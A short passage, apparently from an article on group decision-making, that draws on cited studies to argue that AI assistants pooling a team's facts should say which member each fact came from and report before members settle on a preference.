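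### Getting the facts back to the members

Even assistants that pool information perfectly have to pass the result on to people. In Zercher and colleagues' study, teams mostly set aside facts that only an AI held, so the members' assistants should say which member each fact came from. A bare recommendation of X would contradict what Ana, Ben and Cleo each believe without giving them a reason to change their minds.

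The timing of the report could matter as much as its contents. Faulmüller and colleagues found that people chose much better when they saw everyone's facts before stating a preference. The assistants would therefore probably help more if they conferred before their users settled on an option than if they waited until the night before the meeting, when Ana has already been leaning towards Y for a week.
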